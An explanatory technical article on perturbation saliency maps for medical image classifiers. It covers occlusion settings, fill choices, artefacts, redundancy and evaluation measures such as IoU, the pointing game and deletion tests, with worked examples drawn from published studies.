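# Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Locating Clinical Features: Noise, Settings and Lesion Size

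## What a perturbation saliency map measures

A perturbation saliency map is a heatmap, usually laid over the original image, that shows which parts of the image a classifier depended on. To make one, a user alters one part of the image, runs the classifier again and records how much its output changes, then repeats this for many other parts. In medical imaging, users usually hope the bright area of the map will fall on the clinical feature, meaning the visible sign of disease, such as a nodule, a mass or a pocket of fluid.

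People want such maps because most medical classifiers are trained only on image-level labels, which record that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, for example, but not where in the lungs it is. These labels are easy to produce, since software can extract them from the reports radiologists already write. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, labelled 405 reports from one hospital by hand, fitted a language-processing model to them, and used it to label the rest of the hospital's X-rays. Outlines of the disease take far more work, because a radiologist has to draw each one. For example, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, trained their classifiers on 223,414 chest X-rays with yes-or-no labels for 14 categories and no locations.

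The classifier produces a number for each category, and the map explains one of these numbers, called the score. The score can be a probability *p* or the corresponding log-odds *z*, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A fall in log-odds from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. A map drawn in probabilities can therefore be nearly blank when the classifier is very confident.

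### The basic experiment

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a photo classifier identifies the object in a picture or just uses the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. On a photo of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and a nearby ball still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". On a photo of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to text on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. This is a good reason to measure the output directly rather than infer it from activity inside the network.

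Write *f*(*x*) for the score on image *x*, and *x*_R for the same image with region *R* altered. The importance of the region is then

importance(*R*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_R).

A large positive value means that altering the region lowered the score, so the region had supported the prediction. A negative value means that altering it raised the score, so the region had counted against the prediction. A value near zero means only that altering this region, alone and in this way, made little difference. The formula contains only a classifier and two versions of one image, so anything a doctor learns about disease from the map has to come through the classifier.

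Researchers still run the experiment on medical scans in more or less its original form. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) describes occlusion maps for a classifier of brain scans. The maps were fairly concentrated for scans from ADNI, a large research collection, and more diffuse for scans from a Latin American cohort, on which the classifier also performed worse. Because the maps came from a few representative scans, they suggest that something differed between the two groups but don't show what.

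### Three ways to choose what to alter

Methods differ mainly in which regions they alter, and they fall into three families:

- **Sliding patches** cover one block of the image at a time and move it along by a fixed distance, the stride, as Zeiler and Fergus did.
- **Random masks** cover many scattered parts at once. A mask is a grid of values from 0 to 1 that sets how far each pixel stays or changes. In the best-known version, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw many masks at random and give each pixel the average score over the masked images in which it stayed visible.
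- **Optimised masks** come from a search. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score (deletion), or the smallest region that suffices to keep it (preservation).

Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid on both sides, and either pocket alone is enough for the classifier to detect it. Covering one pocket leaves the other visible, so the score hardly changes and both pockets look unimportant. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of occlusion, which tests one region at a time and so misses features that work together. Random and optimised masks can cover both pockets at once, but an optimised mask tends to cover only as much as is needed to change the score. Fong and Vedaldi's search picked out the face of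 a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck, and a search on a scan could similarly return only a fragment of a tumour.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, two other common kinds of heatmap, alter no pixels. A gradient map shows the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, which is the effect of a vanishingly small change. The slope can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even if removing the whole region would change the answer (Rahman and colleagues note that occlusion has a version of this problem too). Fong and Vedaldi argue against reading slopes as importance, using the example of a linear classifier *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Its gradient is *w* whatever the image, so every patient would get the same map. Grad-CAM takes the activations in a late layer of the network, weights them by gradients, adds them up and stretches the coarse result to the size of the image. Both methods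 are quick but need access to the inside of the network. Sliding patches and random masks need only its inputs and outputs, but they are slower because they run the classifier again for every alteration. Optimised masks also edit the image, but normally use gradients to decide how.

### What the classifier used and where the disease is

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the classifier used, and localisation is how well the map matches the region that experts marked as diseased. If the classifier has learned to use something other than the disease, a faithful map will localise the disease poorly.

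Chest X-rays are a well-known example. Technicians put a small metal "L" or "R" in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of this laterality marker varies between hospitals. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of X-rays from one hospital were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from another. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. The markers were especially strong clues to the hospital, but most other parts of the image also indicated it.

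In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether classifiers rely on the markers. The classifiers' saliency maps often highlighted the markers, so the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The swap repeats the basic perturbation experiment by hand with a realistic replacement, and it is much better evidence that the classifiers use the markers than a highlighted area on a saliency map.

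If a patient has pneumonia at the base of the left lung but the classifier relies on the marker, a faithful map will be bright in the corner of the film and dark over the pneumonia. That map would fail when graded against a radiologist's outline. A map that was bright over the pneumonia would get a perfect score, but it would hide the fact that the classifier isn't using the lungs. Wienholt and colleagues similarly argue that a map that perfectly outlines fluid around the lung is still a poor explanation if the classifier's decision was based on something else. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the cases where a map points outside the expert's box may be the most informative.

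### Measuring each property

Two measures of localisation recur in this literature. Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions by dividing the area they share by the area they cover between them:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A heatmap has no edges, so the user must first pick a cut-off and count everything brighter as the map's region. IoU also drops sharply when the map spreads beyond the lesion. If a lesion measures 20 by 20 pixels and the map marks a 40 by 40 square that contains it, the IoU is 400/1,600, or 0.25.

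Hit rate, a less strict measure, is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the expert's region. Papers often call this test the pointing game. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured it on 520 chest X-ray findings that radiologists had also located by marking one point each. The radiologists scored 0.888. Grad-CAM scored 0.575 on a convolutional network and 0.381 on a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Scores varied widely around these averages. On the convolutional network, the rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. Some of that gap may be due to size, because a random point's chance of landing inside a region is proportional to the region's area,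 and a heart is large. A low rate also does not show whether the map or the classifier is at fault.

Faithfulness needs a different kind of test, usually the deletion and insertion tests from Petsiuk and colleagues. In the deletion test, the user ranks the pixels by their value on the map, removes them starting with the most important, and plots the classifier's score against the fraction removed. If the map marks the pixels the classifier relies on, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image stripped of detail and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a fast rise in the score and a large area under the curve. Neither test needs an expert to annotate the image. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends pairing a pixel-alteration test of this kind with the pointing game, because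 a map that passes the pixel-alteration test but fails the pointing game may reveal a classifier that works well for a strange reason.

These tests also have a weakness, because removing a pixel means replacing it with something else. Petsiuk and colleagues worried that pasting an oval piece of a photo onto a blank canvas might make the classifier predict a balloon, so they began the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

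*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a breast MRI study, shows how much the deletion method matters. When the researchers blacked out parts of the scan, deletion in the order given by Grad-CAM produced an area of 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for random order. When they made the network skip the chosen parts instead, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. The classifier and the heatmaps were the same both times. The likely cause is an artefact response, a change in score that comes from the unnatural look of the blacked-out scan and would happen wherever the black went. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the exact figures may not carry over to a stronger one, but a deletion score means little unless the study also states how it deleted parts of the scan. Perturbation maps deserve extra suspicion here because a map made with grey squares has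 some advantage in a test that also uses grey.

Localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with and without a reward for Grad-CAM maps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the reward, the localisation hit rate rose from 27% to 36%. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third faithfulness test did not change. The insertion and deletion changes are no larger than the variation between the five splits of the data, so neither is good evidence of a change in faithfulness.

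A sensible-looking map does not reliably indicate a correct prediction. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct from incorrect positive predictions. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, it did no better than chance (AUC 0.484), while the classifier's own confidence margin reached 0.646. In Hanoi, the map measure was somewhat informative (0.618), but the confidence margin was still better (0.685).

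### Fixing the scale before knowing the size

Before measuring anything, the user must choose the size of the altered region and what will replace it. The right size depends on the size of the clinical feature, which is often what the user made the map to find out. A patch several times wider than a small nodule hides the nodule together with ribs and blood vessels, and any of these could account for the drop in score. The same patch may be far too small for a large pocket of fluid, leaving so much fluid visible that the score doesn't change. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the same problem in tissue slides, where large masks can remove several features at once and small ones amplify noise, which has several sources in a sliding-patch map.

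In the other families, different settings control this choice. With random masks, the user sets the coarseness of the grid used to generate them. With optimised masks, the search determines the size of the region, but the user still sets how heavily to penalise a large region and how smooth its outline must be. Fong and Vedaldi's standard settings, which include a 28 by 28 grid and two penalty weights of 0.0001 and 0.01, are for a network that recognises everyday objects in photographs and may not suit a mammogram. Rahman and colleagues warn that this method is highly sensitive to such settings and that poor choices can produce meaningless maps.

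The replacement, or fill, is also a choice. Air looks black on an ordinary chest X-ray, so the classifier may treat a black square over a patch of fluid as air rather than as missing information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, because it must define what it means for part of the input to be absent. They want studies to report that definition along with the heatmap. For a perturbation map, that means reporting at least the score, the size and shape of the altered regions, and the fill.

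## Running an occlusion scan

An occlusion scan produces a perturbation saliency map by sliding a patch across the image. The user needs a trained classifier, an image and four settings: the patch size, the stride, the fill and the score. The procedure has changed little since Zeiler and Fergus published it in 2013:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the score.
2. Place the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, run the classifier on this altered copy and record the new score.
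3. Restore the covered pixels, move the patch one stride to the right and repeat. At the end of each row, go back to the left edge and one stride down.
4. Subtract each new score from the original score.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid of numbers to the size of the image and display it as a colour overlay.

The map value at each position is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_R), the importance of the region *R* under the patch. If a classifier gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.92 for pneumonia, and 0.61 once the patch covers the base of the left lung, the map value at that position is 0.31.

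Some occlusion maps show the probability itself, without the subtraction. Zeiler and Fergus plotted it this way, so important regions had low values. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, also returns the probability measured with the patch in place. Its documentation describes the important regions as those with more negative values, although a probability is never negative. A reader who expects the map to show the drop in score will mistake the lesion for the least important area.

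Zeiler and Fergus also recorded which class scored highest at each position, and MONAI returns this second map too. It is useful when the classifier chooses among several diseases, because it shows whether covering a region changes the predicted class or only lowers the classifier's confidence in it.

### Stride, overlap and enlargement

The stride determines how many measurements the map contains. Along a side of *L* pixels, a patch *p* pixels wide that moves *s* pixels at a time has

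*n* = ⌊(*L* − *p*)/*s*⌋ + 1

positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Multiplying the numbers for each side gives the total number of runs. On a 320 by 320 image, a 40-pixel patch with a 40-pixel stride has 8 positions per side, or 64 in all. With a 20-pixel stride it has 15 per side, or 225 in all. Halving the stride therefore makes a flat image take about four times as long, and a three-dimensional scan about eight times.

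When the stride equals the patch width, the patches tile the image and cover each pixel once. With a shorter stride they overlap, and the software has to combine several measurements for each pixel, which MONAI does by averaging. MONAI's default patch is 16 pixels wide with a 25% overlap, so the stride is 12 pixels. Averaging makes the map smoother but sharpens it less than the extra measurements might suggest, because a healthy pixel still picks up some of the lesion's signal whenever one patch covers both.

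The last step, enlarging the map, adds no information. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) used the 40-pixel patch and stride from the example above and enlarged their maps by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps by blending the nearest measured values. This turns an 8 by 8 grid of 64 measurements into a smooth picture with 102,400 pixels. If the X-ray shows 40 cm of the body from side to side, each patch covers a 5 cm square, and any finer contour comes from the interpolation.

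Enlarging the map can also shift features. A 28-pixel patch with a 14-pixel stride on a 224-pixel image gives 15 positions per side, with the first patch centred at pixel 14 and the last at pixel 210. Stretching the 15 by 15 grid to fill the image moves those centres to about 7.5 and 216.5, so features near the border shift outwards by six or seven pixels. That hardly matters for a large mass, but it could turn a hit into a miss for a small nodule. Placing each value at its patch's true position avoids the problem.

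### Probability or log-odds

Log-odds keep a map readable when the classifier is very confident, but they also magnify changes that make no practical difference. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a fall of 2.3 in log-odds, the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09, though only the second would change a clinician's mind about the patient. Probability is therefore better for testing whether a region could alter the diagnosis. Log-odds are usually the better default for locating a clinical feature, because obvious disease often produces the most confident predictions and so the faintest probability maps.

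Most published studies seem to use probability. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* (Sravani and Koppu, 2026) defines its map as a drop in probability, and MONAI also uses probability unless the user turns the conversion off.

The result also depends on whether the network uses a sigmoid or a softmax to calculate probabilities. A sigmoid converts each output separately, so a patient can have a high probability of several diseases at once. A softmax makes the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1, so the probability of melanoma can fall because the patch made the image look more like a harmless mole, even if the evidence for melanoma is unchanged. With softmax, the network's raw output for a class is also not its log-odds, which the user has to calculate from the probability as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

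By default, MONAI's code applies sigmoid if the input image has one channel and softmax if it has more. A grey X-ray stored as three identical colour channels therefore goes through softmax, even if the developers trained the classifier to score each disease separately. Users can prevent this by supplying their own conversion function.

### Published settings and their cost

Settings differ widely between clinical studies. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) made maps of lung CT scans and asked 36 radiologists to describe the highlighted areas. In *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026) ran an occlusion scan on a network that predicts autopsy findings from brain MRI. The table compares these two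 studies with the chest X-ray and skin studies. Its run counts are for one network and exclude the single run on the original image.

| Study | Image size | Patch | Stride | Map size | Runs | Share of image covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saporta and colleagues | Chest X-ray, 320×320 | 40×40 | 40 | 8×8 | 64 | 1.6% |
| Sravani and Koppu | Skin image, 224×224 | 28×28 | 14 | 15×15 | 225 | 1.6% |
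| Gandomkar and colleagues | Lung CT, 128×128×128 | 4×4×4 | 4 | 32×32×32 | 32,768 | 0.003% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Brain MRI, 91×109×91 | 3×3×3 | 3 | 30×36×30 | 32,400 | 0.003% |

The patches in the two flat images hide about 500 times as large a share of the picture as the blocks in the two volumes. A block that hides 0.003% of a scan will rarely change the score much, so the resulting map consists mostly of very small differences.

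The number of runs also rises when a study uses several networks or many patients. Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps of ten networks for each finding, which takes 640 runs per finding on a single X-ray. Sravani and Koppu combine three networks, so their 225 positions take 675 runs. They report that an ordinary classification takes under 100 milliseconds, so a scan should take less than 23 seconds even one position at a time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged maps from 100 people, which took about 3.2 million runs. Gandomkar and colleagues call computing time one of the method's main drawbacks and say the method was feasible for them because they had only 20 images. Moving their block one voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) at a time would have taken almost two million runs per scan.

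Occlusion takes even more computation on pathology slides. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) cut prostate slides of roughly 105,000 by 222,000 pixels into tiles of 512 by 512. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per tile and 30 to 90 minutes per slide, while four methods that need only one pass through the network took 0.04 to 0.11 seconds per tile. Occlusion also used about 36 GB of graphics memory, against 2.5 GB or less for the others, presumably because it processed many altered copies at once. Switching to HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. The paper doesn't give the patch size or stride, so it is hard to know how much time a coarser occlusion scan would have saved.

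Few of these studies explain their settings. Sravani and Koppu say that a 28-pixel patch and 14-pixel stride balance computing time against detail, which is a reasonable argument but not a test of those settings. Gandomkar and colleagues took their block size from an earlier lung CT study. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their cube without saying why they chose it. Saporta and colleagues also give no reason for 40 pixels, although they used validation images to tune how much they smoothed the maps from three competing methods. A better patch size might have helped occlusion in that comparison.

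A mammography study, *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* (2026), promises an empirical evaluation of patch size and stride but gives results for only one combination, a "20%" square with a 22-pixel stride on a 224-pixel image. The patch is about 45 pixels wide and the scan takes 81 runs if the 20% refers to width, or about 100 pixels and 36 runs if it refers to area. Anyone repeating the scan would need the patch size in pixels. The study describes its occlusion maps as low-resolution and pixelated, as expected from a grid of at most 9 by 9.

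### Why the map is noisy when nothing is random

Running the same occlusion scan twice gives the same map, apart from tiny rounding differences. The maps still tend to look noisy, with bright spots in healthy tissue and gaps inside lesions. When Gandomkar and colleagues showed their maps to radiologists, nearly all identified several highlighted areas as blood vessels and one as rib or diaphragm.

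A standard occlusion scan has no sampling noise, which is the variation in a map that comes from drawing masks at random. Its irregularities are the same every time, so repeating the scan cannot average them away. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an exception, a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the patch with random pixel values. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* independent masks, so using four times as many masks halves it.

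#### Artefact responses

A patch hides tissue, but it also adds four straight edges and four corners that probably never appeared in the training images, and these may change the score. This effect can vary across the image, because a mid-grey square is barely visible over soft tissue but stands out over a dark lung. Part of the map may therefore reflect only the contrast between the patch and its surroundings. MONAI's default patch has a softer outline because it fades out towards its edges.

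Sometimes the patch may resemble the disease. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the absence of normal lung markings near the chest wall. A plain patch also has no lung markings, so it may leave the score almost unchanged when placed over the collapsed area and could raise it when placed over healthy lung. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set their cubes to zero, which is black. Fluid is also dark on their type of MRI, so a black cube may resemble lost brain tissue.

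Averaging maps over patients reduces quirks specific to one person, but it can preserve an artefact response that everyone shares. In the brain study, the researchers aligned all the scans to one template before averaging the maps. If a black cube at the edge of the brain changes the score similarly for most people, the average map will show that effect clearly.

An artefact can be hard to tell from a real finding. Venugopal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2020) made occlusion maps for 103 lung nodules in *Unboxing AI*, the source of Gandomkar and colleagues' block size. Bright areas inside the nodule were more common in nodules classified as malignant. Bright rims and separate bright spots nearby, which the researchers call satellite heat, were more common in those classified as benign. A bright rim could mean that the network uses the nodule's margin, as radiologists do. It could also appear because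 a block that straddles the margin cuts an unnatural notch into it. A useful check is to cover similar-looking tissue that can't contain the clinical feature. If the score falls just as much there, the drop over the lesion is weak evidence that the classifier used the lesion.

#### Grid effects

The map also depends on where the lesion lies relative to the patches. Suppose a square lesion is the same size as the patch and the patches do not overlap. If the lesion lines up with a patch, that patch covers all of it. If it is shifted half a patch across and half a patch down, four patches each cover a quarter of it. If the classifier can still recognise the disease from three quarters of the lesion, the map will show a bright spot in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

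Overlap reduces this effect. With a stride of half the patch width, the best-placed patch covers at least 56% of such a lesion, compared with 25% without overlap. In three dimensions, the figures are 42% and 12.5%. A simple test is to repeat the scan starting half a stride further in and compare the two maps. Spots that vanish after the shift are probably due largely to the grid's position.

The network also samples the image on a grid. Zeiler and Fergus found that the four-pixel step in an earlier network's first layer caused regular false patterns in the second layer, so they reduced the step to two. Moving a patch by a few pixels may therefore change the score slightly, even when the patch hides much the same tissue.

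#### Saturated scores

A score is saturated when it is so close to its limit that removing real evidence barely changes it. This happens to the probability when the classifier is very confident. A map of such a score should look almost blank, but display software often hides this by stretching the colours. Saporta and colleagues, for example, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. After that step, a map with a largest drop of 0.006 looks as vivid as one with a largest drop of 0.6, and any small artefact responses become more visible. Labelling the colour bar in the original units lets the reader tell the two maps apart.

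#### Redundant evidence

Redundancy is harder to fix, because the problem lies in covering one place at a time. Suppose an X-ray shows two lesions, and each one alone would give a probability of 0.9. If the classifier treats them as independent reasons to report the disease, the score is

1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.9) = 0.99.

Covering either lesion lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90, a drop of only 0.09, while covering both lowers it to 0. In a patient with just one of these lesions, covering it would cause a drop of 0.90, so the second lesion makes the first look ten times less important. With three such lesions, the score is 0.999 and each drop is only 0.009, so the map gets fainter as the number of lesions increases.

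Redundancy also distorts comparisons between lesions. If two lesions would give probabilities *a* and *b* on their own, covering the first lowers the score by *a*(1 − *b*). If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, covering the stronger lesion lowers the score by 0.45 and covering the weaker one lowers it by 0.05. The weaker lesion alone would give a probability of 0.5, but on the map it is one ninth as bright as the other and could easily fall below a cut-off.

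Switching to log-odds partly helps. In the example with two equal lesions, covering one lowers the log-odds from 4.60 to 2.20, which would be easy to see. A real classifier still gives some probability when both are covered, so the log-odds stay finite. If that probability is 0.01, covering both lowers the log-odds by about 9.2, while the two separate drops of 2.4 add up to only 4.8, so about half of the combined effect is still missing from the map.

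Measuring the rest requires covering both lesions in the same run. Testing every pair of positions would take 2,016 runs for the 8 by 8 chest X-ray grid, which is manageable. For the lung CT grid it would take about 537 million runs, and three lesions would require testing triples of positions.

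## Choosing what replaces the covered tissue

A user can delete a word from a sentence, but a conventional image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a patch that covers tissue has to be filled with something. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* that a grey pixel in a photograph means the colour grey, not missing information.

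The fill therefore determines what the scan is compared with. If the patch on a chest X-ray is black, the comparison is with a patient who has air in that spot. If it is synthetic lung, the comparison is with a patient who is healthy there. Two fills can give quite different maps of the same scan without either map containing a mistake.

### Constants, blur and noise

Fong and Vedaldi write a constant or noise fill as a blend. If *m*(*u*) is the mask value at pixel *u*, *x*(*u*) the original pixel and *r*(*u*) the replacement, the new pixel is

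*m*(*u*)*x*(*u*) + (1 − *m*(*u*))*r*(*u*).

For a constant fill, *r* is a single colour. For noise, it is a random value drawn separately for each pixel, and for a local mean, it is the average of nearby uncovered pixels. Blur instead smooths the original pixels, and the mask determines how strongly.

The table shows roughly how each fill looks on three kinds of scan. The retinal scan is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) image, a cross-section of the layers at the back of the eye in which fluid looks dark.

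| Fill | Chest X-ray | Lung CT | Retinal OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Air | Air | A pocket of fluid |
| Average grey of the whole dataset | A hazy patch on the dark lung | A solid block, like a mass | A flat slab across the layers |
| Local mean | Smooth lung without vessels | Smooth lung without vessels | Layers merged into one shade |
| Blur | Large opacities remain | Small nodules fade | Thin layers merge, large fluid pockets remain |
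| Noise | A square of coarse grain | Grain like that of a low-dose scan | Speckle without layers |

The meaning of a zero fill depends on how the scan is stored, so it needs checking. In raw CT values, zero is the density of water and air is about −1,000, so a zero fill puts a block of water in the lung. After software rescales the scan to run from 0 to 1, the same fill usually means air. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which compares fills on photographs and satellite images, fills the photographs with the standard average colour of a large photo collection but calculates separate values for each satellite band. The photo average is slightly brown, so on an X-ray stored as three identical channels it would be the only coloured area. *Hide and Seek* also warns that negative noise values can wrap around to nearly the maximum brightness in some image formats. On a mammogram, these white specks could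 look like microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer.

Blur removes small features much better than large ones. If a bright spot fades outwards as a Gaussian curve with standard deviation *s*, a blur with standard deviation *σ* leaves it with *s*²/(*s*² + *σ*²) of its peak contrast. With *σ* = 10 pixels, Fong and Vedaldi's maximum, a microcalcification with *s* = 1 keeps about 1% of its contrast and an opacity with *s* = 50 keeps about 96%. Blurring the opacity would barely change the score, so the map would be dark there even if the classifier relied on the opacity. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs.

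### Scores on unfamiliar images

If a classifier was trained only on intact scans, its response to a grey square may be unpredictable. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. The measured drop in score combines the effect of losing the tissue with an artefact caused by the fill, and a single measurement can't separate them.

Jain and colleagues tested how large the artefact response can get. They divided 10,000 everyday photographs into 196 squares each and progressively blacked out the squares. Even when they began with the squares least relevant to the subject, a standard convolutional network soon changed its predictions. The new predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little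 to do with the photograph. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias. Filling the squares with average colour, random colours or random pixels gave similar results, while blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The bias also affected heatmaps. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. They made maps with each of eight fill colours. For the convolutional network, maps of the same photograph made with different fill colours agreed only slightly more than random maps would on which regions were most important.

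Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the problem in medical images too. They put black squares on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue slides. In one example, the classifier detected a brain tumour, then switched to "healthy" when the squares covered other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central squares, where tumours were most likely to be.

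To measure the bias, they compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after masking. If *p*ₖ is the share of original images assigned to class *k* and *q*ₖ the share of masked ones, the bias is

Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

The measure is zero if the shares don't change. If masking moves a classifier from half "healthy" and half "tumour" to 80% "healthy", it is 0.19. Random squares sometimes hide the tumour, so some of that change may be correct, and the measure probably overstates the bias. Sridhar and colleagues also found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image the squares cover. A sliding patch that hides 1.6% of an X-ray should therefore cause less bias than a random mask that hides half of it.

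One remedy is to leave the covered area out of the classifier's input. Vision transformers allow this because they split an image into squares, called tokens, and can run without some of them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the image were left out. Retraining the convolutional network on partly blacked-out images also helped, but the resulting map explains the retrained network, which may not be the one a hospital uses.

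Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, which often reduced the bias as well as remedies that need more computation. However, they fit the correction to reproduce the original prediction from the masked image, even when the mask hides the tumour. The correction could therefore shrink real effects along with artefact responses.

### Sampling likely values from the surroundings

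Another remedy is to make the altered image look more normal. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace each patch with values that are likely given the pixels around it:

1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a window of 14 by 14 that contains it.
2. Draw new values for the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, a simple statistical model of how neighbouring pixels vary together, given the rest of the window.
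3. Run the classifier on the altered image.
4. Repeat with ten draws in total and average the probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

If the original probability is 0.9 and the average over the ten draws is 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5. Zintgraf and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so the patch gets a value of log₂(9/1.5), or about 2.6. Random draws add sampling noise, although the researchers saw no significant difference when they used more than ten.

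They compared conditional sampling with copying patches from the same position in other photographs. Conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more closely on the object, but took 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the network. They also tried it on brain MRI scans from people with and without HIV. The maps were less scattered than a plot of the classifier's weights, but the classifier was right only 69.3% of the time, and the researchers claim no medical validity for the result.

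A patch gets a high value under this method only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings, which is a problem for large lesions. If a patch is in the middle of a wide area of pneumonia, the sampled values will probably look like more pneumonia. The map could then be bright around the edge of the disease and dark in the centre.

Yi and colleagues object that a normal distribution is too crude a model of real images. In their example, a network assigned a probability of 0.44 to the correct species in a photo of a bird. Replacing part of the bird with sampled values lowered this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. The background therefore looked more important than the bird, most likely because the sampled pixels looked unnatural. When they drew the values from a neural network trained to predict patches from their surroundings,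 changing the background had no notable effect.

### Generated tissue

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use neural networks to fill removed regions with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. They first removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, which should leave the subject recognisable. The classifier's probability for the correct class stayed much higher when their two inpainting networks filled in the pixels than when average colour, blur or noise replaced them.

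They then searched for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, using each fill in turn, and scored the maps on 50,000 photographs with two measures, for which lower is better. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the marked region has an IoU of 0.5 or less with the box a person drew. The saliency metric is lower when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it.

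| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local mean | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The most realistic fill, from the generative adversarial network, had the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error. Its maps also had the smallest share of marked area outside the human-drawn boxes, so they seem to have marked compact parts of the object that the classifier needed. The local mean had the lowest localisation error, so a simple fill may be enough when the only goal is to find the object.

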